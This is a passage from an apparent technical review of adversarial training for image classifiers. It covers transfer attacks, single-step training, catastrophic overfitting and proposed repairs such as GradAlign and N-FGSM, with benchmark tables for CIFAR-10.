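Tramèr and colleagues entered an ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 in a 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where defenses faced attacks written without access to them. It placed first of 70 entries in the first round, with 95.3% accuracy on images chosen to be easy. They then published the weights, and most of the top defenses in the final round built on them. The defense with the best worst-case accuracy randomly altered each image before passing it to the published network, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy under every submitted attack, including those that targeted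 the published weights. The overall winner, which used a separate denoising method, had higher average accuracy but fell to 11.8% under some attacks.

### Stronger transfer attacks

Kannan and colleagues lowered the black-box accuracy of ensemble adversarial training on Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%. They used a multi-step attack aimed at a random wrong class and computed it on a network trained with adversarial logit pairing. This variant of adversarial training also makes a network's outputs similar for an image and its altered copy. Tramèr and colleagues had found single-step attacks the most harmful because multi-step perturbations from their source networks transferred poorly. Kannan and colleagues suggested that their own attack transferred well because its source network had trained on multi-step examples.

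Even after falling to 47.1%, the ensemble method matched Kannan and colleagues' best black-box result on ImageNet, which was 46.7% for their logit-paired network. Their network trained on PGD examples without pairing scored 36.5%. By the standards used for other variants, the ensemble method's drop was large but not yet a collapse.

Other attacks were more effective. The attack in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) accumulates gradients across steps, so each step also depends on the earlier ones. The researchers held out one network at a time and computed the attack on six others, which could include adversarially trained ones. It fooled adversarially trained targets, including ensemble-trained ones, about 60% of the time. *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021) averaged a success rate of 94.6% against three robust models, using only four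 source networks with standard training. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) reported success rates of 92.8% to 98.5% against adversarially trained models, again including ensemble-trained ones.

These success rates are not directly comparable with Kannan and colleagues' accuracies because the image sets and attack goals differ, but they largely undermine the original claim of black-box robustness. The published networks are now used mainly as targets for new transfer attacks, as in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025).

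### Penalties for a curved loss

Other researchers still generated single-step attacks from the network's own weights, but tried to penalize the degenerate solution. Vivek and Babu proposed three regularizers, extra terms in the training loss that are each large when the network shows a symptom of gradient masking.

The first regularizer penalizes the squared distance between the logits for an FGSM image and the logits for a multi-step version of the same image. One multi-step example per batch was enough. The second regularizer replaces the multi-step example with one from Tramèr and colleagues' randomized attack, so it needs no iteration at all. The third compares the FGSM loss at a small budget with the loss at the full budget:

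max(0, L_small − τ · L_full)

τ is a constant below 1, set to 0.6 for CIFAR-10. In the one-dimensional example, with the small budget set to half the full budget, L_small is 3 and L_full is 0, so the penalty is 3. For the robust network with loss 0.1t, L_small is 0.05 and τ · L_full is 0.06, so there is no penalty.

Vivek and Babu's results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 were as follows.

| Training method | Unaltered images | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
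|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.04% | 98.54% | 0.01% |
| FGSM with first regularizer (multi-step) | 84.68% | 56.85% | 46.81% |
| FGSM with second regularizer (randomized) | 83.51% | 56.38% | 49.07% |
| FGSM with third regularizer (two budgets) | 80.95% | 50.63% | 40.13% |
| PGD | 86.30% | 53.96% | 47.92% |

The regularizers, not just the extra examples, produced the gain. On MNIST, networks trained on the same mixture of FGSM and multi-step examples scored 0.97% under 100-step PGD without the first regularizer and 88.76% with it. Without the regularizer, Vivek and Babu had to add multi-step examples equal to at least 40% of the batch size to gain much robustness.

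The second regularizer has also held up under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Sriramanan and colleagues trained a smaller CIFAR-10 network with the same penalty and measured 43.72% accuracy, compared with 44.57% for PGD training on the same architecture. They work in the laboratory that developed the regularizer, so this was not an independent check, but AutoAttack leaves little room for favorable tuning. The idea is still in use. *SORA* (2026) compares its method with a 2024 regularizer by Rocamora and colleagues, which penalizes any departure of the loss from a straight line between two random points in the allowed region.

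Vivek and Babu's other repair, dropout scheduling, treats masking as a form of overfitting early in training. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each update, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Tramèr and colleagues had already noticed that dropping random input pixels protected one of their MNIST architectures. Its approximation ratio after FGSM training was 8% with the dropout and 1% without it. The dropout helped their other architectures only slightly.

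Vivek and Babu placed dropout after every nonlinear layer. They started with a high dropout rate, 50% on CIFAR-10, and lowered it steadily to zero by the middle of training. The resulting network scored 45.66% under seven-step PGD, compared with 47.23% for PGD training and 0.09% for FGSM training without the dropout schedule. An epoch took 187 seconds instead of 820. Accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 82.01% against 85.70%.

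Seven-step PGD is a fairly weak test, so Vivek and Babu also ran PGD with more steps. Accuracy fell slightly at first and then leveled off, which is evidence against the kind of masking that made plain FGSM training fail. They did not run AutoAttack, and PGD alone can't reliably measure a gap as small as the 1.6 points between their method and PGD training.

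## Fast adversarial training and its sudden loss of robustness

By 2019 most researchers regarded single-step training as a failure, because the networks it produced had almost no robustness to multi-step attacks. Two methods changed that view. "Free" adversarial training (2019) reduced the computation needed for adversarial training to about that of ordinary training, and fast adversarial training (2020) made FGSM work by adding a random start. The published networks still have real robustness under AutoAttack. But with a larger step size, a larger ε or a longer training schedule, a network trained with these methods can lose all its robustness within about an epoch, even as its accuracy under the training attack improves.

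### Reusing each gradient

One backward pass through a network can compute the gradients of the loss with respect to both the weights and the pixels. PGD training uses only one kind of gradient from each pass, first pixel gradients for the attack and then weight gradients for the update. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) used both kinds from every pass.

Shafahi and colleagues' algorithm adds the current perturbation to a minibatch of images and runs one forward and one backward pass. It updates the weights, moves each pixel's perturbation by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the result to the allowed range. It repeats this m times on the same minibatch, so the perturbation develops over several steps as in PGD, although the weights change between steps. The next minibatch starts with the perturbation left over from the previous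 images. They divided the number of epochs by m, which kept the total computation close to that of ordinary training.

With m = 8, their CIFAR-10 network took 785 minutes to train, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD training. They tested it at ε = 8/255 with 20-step PGD, running the attack from ten random starting points and keeping the most harmful result. Its robust accuracy was 46.33%, slightly above the PGD-trained network's 45.53%. With fewer repeats (m = 2), robust accuracy fell to 33.41%, although accuracy on unaltered images rose from 85.96% to 91.45%.

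### One step from a random start

Wong and colleagues asked why free training worked when plain FGSM training did not, since both take full-sized FGSM steps. One difference was that free training starts from a leftover perturbation instead of from the original image. That perturbation came from other images, so there was little reason to think it was an especially good starting point. They guessed that any non-zero start would do, and built a method with four steps for each minibatch:

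1. Draw a random change for every pixel, uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the shifted image, and move every pixel by a step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Clip any total change larger than ε back to ε.
4. Compute the weight gradient on the resulting image and update the weights.

Suppose ε = 8, α = 10, and a pixel has the value 100 and a positive gradient. If the random start moves the pixel to 97, the step takes it to 107. If the start moves it to 103, the step takes it to 113 and clipping returns it to 108. On average, five pixels in eight end at the edge of the allowed range, and the rest end between 2 and 8 away from their original values. The randomized attack of 2017 used a more restricted start and a shorter step, and training on it gave far less consistent results.

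Wong and colleagues trained an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network in several ways and attacked it at ε = 8/255, using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, leftover start, step 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
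| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Adding a random start raised robust accuracy from zero to 44%, but too large a step eliminated that gain. Wong and colleagues called the method as effective as PGD training, based on a comparison of its 46.06% with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published in 2017. On the same network with similar training techniques, PGD training scored 4.6 points higher than the fast method.

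Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes, compared with about 80 hours for the 2017 network. Most of the speedup came from a smaller network, half-precision arithmetic, and a learning rate that rises and falls once over a short run. With the same changes, PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so replacing PGD with a single step sped up training by less than a factor of three. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, fast training took 12 hours and free training 52, with almost the same robust accuracy (43.43% and 43.28%).

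Wong and colleagues also used formal verification on small MNIST networks. Verification can prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget, so its results do not depend on the strength of any attack. At a budget of 0.1, they verified 96.8% accuracy for FGSM training with a random start and 96.7% for PGD training. They could not verify the networks at 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, or on larger datasets.

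### Accuracy under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein included the published fast and free networks in their AutoAttack evaluation.

| CIFAR-10 network | Reported | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 46.06% | 43.21% | −2.85 |
| Free | 46.19% | 41.47% | −4.72 |
| PGD, 2017 | 47.04% | 44.04% | −3.00 |

Compared with the 2017 network, both results are the mildest grade of failure, a lost advantage. The fast network lost no more than the baseline did. The free network had appeared to match PGD training but finished 2.6 points below it. On MNIST, the fast method did worse, falling from 88.77% to 82.93%, while the PGD-trained network fell only from 89.62% to 88.50%.

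A comparison under matched conditions is less favorable to both methods. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) used more than twenty fast methods to train the same 18-layer network for 100 epochs, keeping the version from each run with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images. Under AutoAttack, FGSM with a random start reached 43.09% accuracy and free training reached 44.34%, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with the same weight averaging. Both fast methods were six to seven points below this PGD baseline, though neither had collapsed. They took about 32 and 33 minutes, compared with 117 for PGD training.

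The random-start runs also varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points across three runs, compared with 0.15 for PGD training.

### The collapse in a training log

Wong and colleagues coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for what happened in the runs that scored 0.00%. Partway through training, robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly disappears, while robustness to the single-step training attack rises. In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training images and worse on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, PGD accuracy falls to zero even on the training images, because the network has overfitted to the single-step attack.

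Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a typical case with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Someone who logged only the training attack would see a sudden, large improvement. That jump is suspicious, since even the best networks on RobustBench score far below 86.7% under AutoAttack.

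The loss of robustness looks less abrupt at a finer timescale. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) repeated plain FGSM training and saved the weights many times per epoch. Most of the fall took about 75 minibatches, less than a fifth of an epoch. Over one 100-minibatch stretch, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The directions of the training attack and PGD had begun to diverge 200 to 300 minibatches earlier, but once-per-epoch measurements gave no consistent warning.

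Images lost their robustness at different times. Pan followed 1,000 held-out images and found that about 16% of those initially robust became vulnerable at least 100 minibatches before the median image. The images that became vulnerable early tended to be those for which the network scored the correct class only slightly above the next-highest class. In a second, independently trained network, images became vulnerable in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.48), so the order depends partly on the images themselves.

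The loss surface continues to change after PGD accuracy collapses. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* tracks one FGSM training run over four epochs of 196 minibatches each. PGD accuracy began to fall after about 140 minibatches and had reached zero by about 392. During this decline, perturbations along the FGSM direction lost their effect at every length tested. Short steps in that direction became more harmful than full ones only after the decline.

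The timing of the collapse varies with the method and schedule. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), plain FGSM training collapsed at around epoch 30 and the random-start version at around epoch 180, while seven-step PGD training did not collapse. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) ran the random-start method 25 times on a 100-epoch schedule with a learning rate that drops in stages, and every run collapsed before epoch 70. Wong and colleagues' method therefore worked partly because they trained for only 15 to 30 epochs.

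### Early stopping and its cost

The collapse also affects training images, so detecting it takes little computation. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues attacked a single training minibatch with five-step PGD. If accuracy suddenly dropped, they stopped training and kept the earlier weights. This raised robust accuracy from 0.00% to 38.86% for the zero-start network and from 0.00% to 40.38% for the network with a random start and a step of 16/255.

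With the zero start, the rescued network's accuracy on unaltered images was 71.14%, 14 points lower than without stopping. Its robust accuracy was about 7 points below the best random-start result and 12 below PGD training. Stopping leaves the network undertrained because it skips the final epochs, whose low learning rates are important for accuracy. Li and colleagues saw the same effect in their longer runs, where networks that collapsed before the first drop in the learning rate had gained less robustness than the usual short schedule gives.

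Early stopping loses more robustness as the perturbation budget ε grows. At ε = 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured robust accuracy of 22.24% for random-start FGSM training with early stopping and 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, keeping the best checkpoint from each plain FGSM run gave 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and only 69.17% on unaltered images.

The check can also fail if its attack is too weak. Pan tested a collapsing network with three PGD steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 6/255. Accuracy under this attack rose to 86% while ten-step PGD showed that the network was losing robustness. A developer relying on three-step PGD would have seen an improvement and continued training.

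Checking robustness once per epoch can miss brief losses. Li and colleagues measured accuracy every 10 minibatches near the end of an apparently successful random-start run and found that the network had lost its robustness and regained it within a few minibatches. This recovery suggested a way to continue training instead of stopping. They tested the network on a validation batch every 20 minibatches and, when accuracy fell by more than 10 points, trained on ten-step PGD examples until robustness returned. With these corrections, even plain FGSM with a zero start stayed robust through a schedule on which the random-start method had collapsed.

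Pan instead resets the weights to a running average of their recent values, which changes too slowly to follow a brief collapse. He combined the reset with a single-step method that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on original and altered images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none of the four runs with it did, and those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts along with the weights.

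### Does a random start prevent the collapse?

Wong and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 at only one budget, ε = 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255, with five random seeds each, and attacked each network at its training budget with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. Plain FGSM worked up to 6/255. The random start, with the recommended step of 1.25ε, extended this to 9/255, but accuracy was 0% at 10/255. The standard budget of 8/255 lies in the narrow range where the random start makes a difference.

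That range depends on the data and the training schedule. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the random-start method already scored 0.00% at 8/255, against 52.08% for ten-step PGD training. On ImageNet at 6/255, it scored 0.1%, while plain FGSM kept 20.6%, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat that experiment with other seeds. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports that on CIFAR-10, with 200 epochs and a learning rate that drops in stages, any step longer than ε led to collapse at ε = 8/255, including the recommended 1.25ε.

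The random start delays the collapse but does not prevent it, and researchers have disagreed about how it helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it helps by making the perturbations more diverse. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε, so in their explanation the network is never trained on smaller changes and becomes robust only to full-sized ones. Their own results offer some evidence against this. With a leftover start and a step of ε, each pixel's change is always −ε, 0 or ε (except where the pixel reaches black or white), yet that network scored 42.37%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by running PGD training and then pushing every pixel's change out to −ε or ε. The network scored 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so it did not need to be trained on intermediate changes.

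They proposed instead that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller. For a start drawn uniformly from the allowed range and a step α of up to 2ε, they calculated the root-mean-square change per pixel:

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With ε = 8 and α = 10, the formula gives about 7.1, while plain FGSM always changes each pixel by 8. With α = 16, the formula also gives 8, because every pixel ends at the edge of the allowed range wherever it starts. The random start failed at this setting in Wong and colleagues' experiment. A smaller change helps because FGSM treats the loss as linear, and the error of that approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance.

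If size is what matters, plain FGSM with a shorter step should work just as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with a step of 7/255 and no randomness, and tested at 8/255. With early stopping, accuracy was 45.35%, versus 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step. The shorter step also has a drawback, because the network never trains on the largest changes an attacker can make.

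Perturbation size cannot be the whole explanation. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* also describes a version of the random-start method without clipping. With ε and α both equal to 8, removing the clipping raises the root-mean-square change from about 6.5 to 9.2. The larger perturbations should have made collapse more likely, but the method worked up to 11/255 instead of 8/255. At 8/255, it scored 47.56%, compared with 43.57% with clipping. Li and colleagues instead propose that a random start makes a later attack likely to find a useful direction, so the network can recover from a brief collapse. Their repair with a few minibatches of PGD supports this account but does not show why the collapse begins.

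### Collapse with other training attacks

Catastrophic overfitting can also occur with one-step attacks other than FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports an experiment with a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary and moves the image just past it, so the step length differs between images. At ε = 8/255, PGD accuracy began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65, a much slower decline than with FGSM.

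The attack also failed differently. Longer steps still harmed the DeepFool-trained network more than short ones, but the attack had begun to produce perturbations too small to be useful for training. A random start prevented the collapse at budgets up to 16/255, though robustness was lower than it should have been. The thesis therefore defines catastrophic overfitting for any pair of attacks, a weaker one used in training and a stronger one in testing.

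Adding a few steps does not always prevent the loss of robustness either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained CIFAR-10 networks with the free method and with two-step PGD. Both methods worked at 8/255, with 45.90% and 48.43% robust accuracy respectively, but not reliably at 16/255.

| Training at ε = 16/255, no early stopping | Unaltered images | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 72.18% | 0.00% |
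| Free, m = 8 | 48.10% | 0.00% |
| PGD, two steps | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD, ten steps | 60.28% | 33.24% |

The two-step average had a standard deviation of 14 points across five runs, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. Results on SVHN at 12/255 were similar. Two-step training averaged 14.30% with a standard deviation of 13 points, while ten-step training scored 38.32%. Free training failed differently there, with all five networks assigning every image to the same class.

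## Causes of catastrophic overfitting and the attempts to prevent it

Researchers agree that catastrophic overfitting occurs when the single-step attack stops finding harmful changes to the input, but they disagree about why a robust network reaches that state so quickly. They have attributed this to the shape of the loss, the size of the gradients, the training images, the features in the data and the path the weights take during training. They have also proposed more than twenty fixes. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, several of these come within one percentage point of PGD training's accuracy under AutoAttack, in about half the training time or less. At 16/255, single-step methods are still several points behind.

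### Loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the worst allowed change exactly when the gradient of the loss is the same throughout the allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly a network meets this condition with a quantity they called gradient alignment:

E[ cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is a random change, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε for each pixel. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch that PGD accuracy fell to zero.

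Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect. It had a single layer of four filters, each a 3 × 3 grid of weights that slid over the image and gave one output per position. The network set negative outputs to zero and combined the rest into class scores. Under FGSM training at ε = 10/255, it collapsed at around epoch 6. By then one filter had become a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

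A simplified count shows how one filter can produce a low cosine between the gradients with and without noise. The gradient passes only through positions where the filter's output is positive. Suppose a filter covers 100 patches of an image, all with equal weight in the score. The cosine is then the number of patches active both with and without noise, divided by the square root of the product of the total active with noise and the total active without it. A Laplace filter gives slightly negative outputs on most of the image, so perhaps 4 patches are active without noise. A little noise pushes about half of the outputs above zero, so 50 patches are active, including 2 of the original 4. The cosine is 2/√(4 × 50), or 0.14. An ordinary filter might have 50 active patches before and after the noise, 48 of them the same, which gives 0.96.

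Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proved that a very wide one-layer network with random initial weights has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5. This helps explain why FGSM training works at first. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

Loss of linearity convincingly explains how FGSM fails, but the explanation nearly restates the failure. It doesn't explain why training turns a nearly linear loss into a sharply curved one after many epochs of steady progress.

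### Small gradients and unusual training examples

ZeroGrad, a 2021 method by Golgooni and colleagues, is based on the idea that tiny gradients make the attack fragile. Under FGSM, a pixel with a gradient of 0.0001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 0.5. The sign of a tiny gradient can flip after a small weight update, which makes part of the perturbation almost arbitrary. ZeroGrad therefore does not move the pixels with the smallest gradients. A companion method, MultiGrad, computes the gradient at three random points and moves only the pixels whose gradient has the same sign at all three.

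*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi et al., 2022) tested both methods on CIFAR-10. With its threshold tuned separately for each ε, ZeroGrad avoided a complete collapse but kept only 13.06% robust accuracy at 16/255. MultiGrad failed in some runs at 14/255. These results do not establish that small gradients cause the collapse, because leaving pixels unchanged also makes the perturbation smaller, and a smaller FGSM step alone postpones the collapse. The average size of the whole gradient was also several orders of magnitude larger after the collapse than before, so the small-gradient explanation can apply only to pixels whose gradients are small compared with the others.

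*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) applies a similar idea. It replaces the sign step with one based on a different norm, so pixels with small gradients move less than pixels with large ones. Training takes 1.02 times as long as with FGSM. The method reached 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but only with a noisy start and a consistency term added, so that score does not measure the new step alone.

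Other researchers have looked at differences between training images. *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training* sorts adversarial examples into categories and finds that changes in accuracy during the collapse match changes in the number of examples in certain categories. For some images, FGSM begins to lower the loss instead of raising it. These examples are as much a symptom of the collapse as a cause, since counting them is another way to measure how often the attack fails.

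Adaptive step sizes are meant to keep the attack from overshooting. A 2022 method by Huang and colleagues sets the step from the size of the gradient, and a 2025 method sets it for each image from the similarity between the random noise and the gradient. *SORA* (2026) uses one limit for the whole minibatch:

α* = min( α_max, α₀ / (1 − v) )

v compares the gradient at the altered image with the gradient at the starting point, and it is 1 if the loss is linear along the step. The constant α₀ is 0.02 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the cap α_max is 2ε. At ε = 8/255, the limit is about 5 levels on the 0-to-255 scale when v is 0, about 10 when v is 0.5, and the maximum of 16 when v is above about 0.68. Each colour value then moves by a random amount up to the limit. Training computes both gradients anyway, and *SORA* uses a running average of v from earlier minibatches, so the adjustment adds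 almost no computation.

*SORA* argues that a network trained at one fixed step length can fit only that length, a problem it calls epsilon overfitting. After collapsing at 8/255, one network had high accuracy under FGSM at 6/255 but low accuracy at 2/255. The paper argues for more varied perturbations, but its ablation supports adjusting the step more than randomizing it. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, removing the adjustment lowered PGD accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random variation lowered it only to 45.35%.

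The cosine between the same two gradients can also give early warning of catastrophic overfitting. In one FGSM run, it began to fall at minibatch 3,775, about 50 minibatches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged.

### Features that can trigger the collapse

Most of this evidence comes from observing networks that collapsed. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) instead caused a collapse by changing the data. They gave each CIFAR-10 class a fixed pattern of +1 and −1 values, multiplied it by a strength β, and added it to every image of that class. They then trained networks with plain FGSM at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, which do not cause a collapse on the original images.

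Weak patterns had little effect on robustness. Very strong patterns made the networks highly robust, because an attacker could not erase them and they were enough to identify the class. When β was close to ε, robust accuracy fell to zero. A network can easily use a pattern of that strength to classify an unaltered image, but an attacker can remove most of it, so a robust network also has to use the harder features of the photograph.

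Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested which information the networks used by showing them images without patterns and images carrying another class's pattern. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, a PGD-trained network used both the photographs and the patterns. A network with standard training used only the patterns. The FGSM-trained network behaved like the PGD-trained one until about epoch 8, when it collapsed and began to rely on the patterns alone. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that catastrophic overfitting is a shortcut that lets a network avoid learning complex robust features.

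This is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation in a training log, because only the data changed. The effect also appeared on four other datasets, in a larger network, and with a different limit on the perturbation. The experiment shows that easy features can trigger a collapse, but not that natural features of this kind cause the usual collapse on unmodified CIFAR-10.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) tracks, on ordinary data, how a network uses features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. After a collapse, the network had almost completely stopped using them. This result is correlational, but it is consistent with the finding that the network loses part of what it learned while it was robust.

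### Why the collapse is sudden

Pan explains the speed of the collapse most directly. He took 12 pairs of weights from an FGSM-trained network around the time it collapsed, each pairing the current weights with a running average of recent ones. He then moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level on every path. On the paths from after the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77%, and the robustness curve bent sharply 60% to 80% of the way along. A steady movement of the weights can therefore cause an abrupt loss of robustness with little change in the training loss.

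Pan describes the movement as drift caused by the random noise of training. Noise cannot fully explain the movement in plain FGSM, because he also finds that its weights drift in a consistent direction. A tendency to learn easy features would push the weights in such a direction. Once the attack weakens, the network is in effect training on unaltered images, so it can use features that fail under attack, and the attack weakens further. This feedback loop fits the measurements and would explain the speed, but these experiments do not test it directly.

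Pan's interventions show that the position of the weights matters. In one run that otherwise collapsed, he reset the weights to their average at a fixed epoch, without any detector, and the final network scored 49.99% under AutoAttack. When he changed the loss instead, accuracy was 7.05%. He tested these changes on a more elaborate single-step method, so they do not establish what starts the drift in plain FGSM training.

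### Penalizing misaligned gradients

If the loss of linearity is a necessary part of the collapse, preventing it should keep the network robust. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

L(θ, x′, y) + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here x′ is the FGSM image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments used λ = 0.2 at ε = 8/255 and λ = 2 at ε = 16/255. Reducing the penalty requires differentiating through the gradients, so training takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training.

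GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting at every perturbation budget tested on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255, although the network trained at 32/255 classified only 23.07% of unaltered images correctly. Against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, GradAlign's accuracy was 47.58% at 8/255 and 28.88% at 16/255, compared with 50.04% and 33.24% for ten-step PGD training. Against AutoAttack, GradAlign's accuracy at the same two budgets was 44.54% and 20.56%.

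Two further experiments add evidence that the direction of the gradient matters. When λ was too small, the collapse returned in some or all runs. Replacing GradAlign with a penalty on the size of the gradient gave an average accuracy of 13.64% at 16/255, with wide variation between runs. A penalty on curvature reached 25.38%. Keeping the loss nearly linear therefore prevents the collapse, whatever first pushes the network away from linearity.

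### More noise and no clipping

De Jorge and colleagues found a much cheaper way to keep the loss nearly linear. Their method, N-FGSM, treats noise as a change to the training image instead of as part of the attack:

x′ = x + η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))

The noise η is uniform between −k and k. By default, k = 2ε and the gradient step size α = ε. Unlike the random-start method of Wong and colleagues, N-FGSM never clips the total change back to ε. With ε = 8, noise might move a pixel from 100 to 112, and the gradient step would then move it to 120 or 104. The total change can be as large as 24.

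The root-mean-square change per pixel is √(k²/3 + α²), or 12.2 in this case, well above the 8 for plain FGSM. N-FGSM still stayed robust on CIFAR-10 up to 24/255, the largest budget de Jorge and colleagues tried. This is further evidence that a random start does more than make perturbations smaller.

The noise is essential. With a gradient step of 10/255, accuracy against attacks of size 8/255 was 0.00% with noise of up to 4/255, but 49.68% with noise of up to 8/255. Longer steps without noise also led to collapse, and noise without a gradient step gave little protection against larger attacks. Clipping reduced robustness because it cancelled part of the gradient step and left the perturbation closer to pure noise.

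N-FGSM takes about as long as plain FGSM. In the same tests, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.36% at 8/255 and 19.00% at 16/255, slightly above GradAlign's 44.11% and 18.40%. Plots of the loss around an image were nearly flat for both methods, so strong noise may achieve indirectly what GradAlign does with an explicit penalty.

### Other changes to the attack and the loss

A 2021 method by Kim, Lee and Lee checks several points along the random-start step and uses the results to choose a step length for each image. De Jorge and colleagues measured its robust accuracy at 33.01% at 8/255 and 1.88% at 16/255, and checking more points did not prevent the failure. A simpler alternative multiplied each pixel's change by a random number between 0 and 1. It avoided the collapse at every budget and was more robust than Kim, Lee and Lee's method, which again suggests that varied perturbations help.

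Several methods reuse earlier perturbations. FGSM-PGI, a 2022 method by Jia and colleagues, starts the attack from perturbations saved earlier in training and penalizes changes in the network's predictions. Storing the perturbations takes memory, and in Pan and Yao's benchmark on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, FGSM-PGI needed 18.57 GB, compared with 4.56 GB for plain FGSM. LIET, the 2025 method that removes label information from the perturbation, needed 4.61 GB and was slightly more robust.

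Sriramanan and colleagues developed two methods, GAT and NuAT, that penalize differences between the network's outputs on original and altered images. GAT penalizes the sum of the squared differences, while NuAT penalizes their nuclear norm, which is computed over a whole minibatch at once. Pan's weight-reset method combines both penalties.

### The repairs compared

The comparison below combines results from two networks with similar 18-layer designs. The PGD results come from De Jorge and colleagues, who trained a PreActResNet-18 for 30 epochs and tested the final weights with 50 steps and ten restarts. The AutoAttack accuracies and training times come from Pan and Yao's 100-epoch benchmark, which uses a ResNet-18 with weight averaging and keeps the best version from each run. Pan tested the reset method under the same conditions. PGD and AutoAttack figures can therefore be compared within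 a column but not across a row.

| Method (CIFAR-10) | PGD, ε = 8/255 | PGD, ε = 16/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | Time (FGSM = 1) | Time (PGD = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 37.28% | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Random start | 46.08% | 0.00% | 43.09% | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Points along the step | 33.01% | 1.88% | 38.33% | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| ZeroGrad | 47.08% | 13.06% | 45.94% | 0.96 | 0.27 |
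| GradAlign | 48.14% | 26.64% | 47.99% | 2.81 | 0.80 |
| N-FGSM | 48.12% | 27.67% | 47.77% | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| GAT | 50.98% | 1.25% | 49.15% | 1.44 | 0.41 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 3.29% | 50.10% | 1.47 | 0.42 |
| FGSM-PGI | – | – | 49.89% | 1.33 | 0.38 |
| LIET | – | – | 49.99% | 1.31 | 0.37 |
| Penalties with weight reset | – | – | 50.45% | 1.9 | 0.54 |
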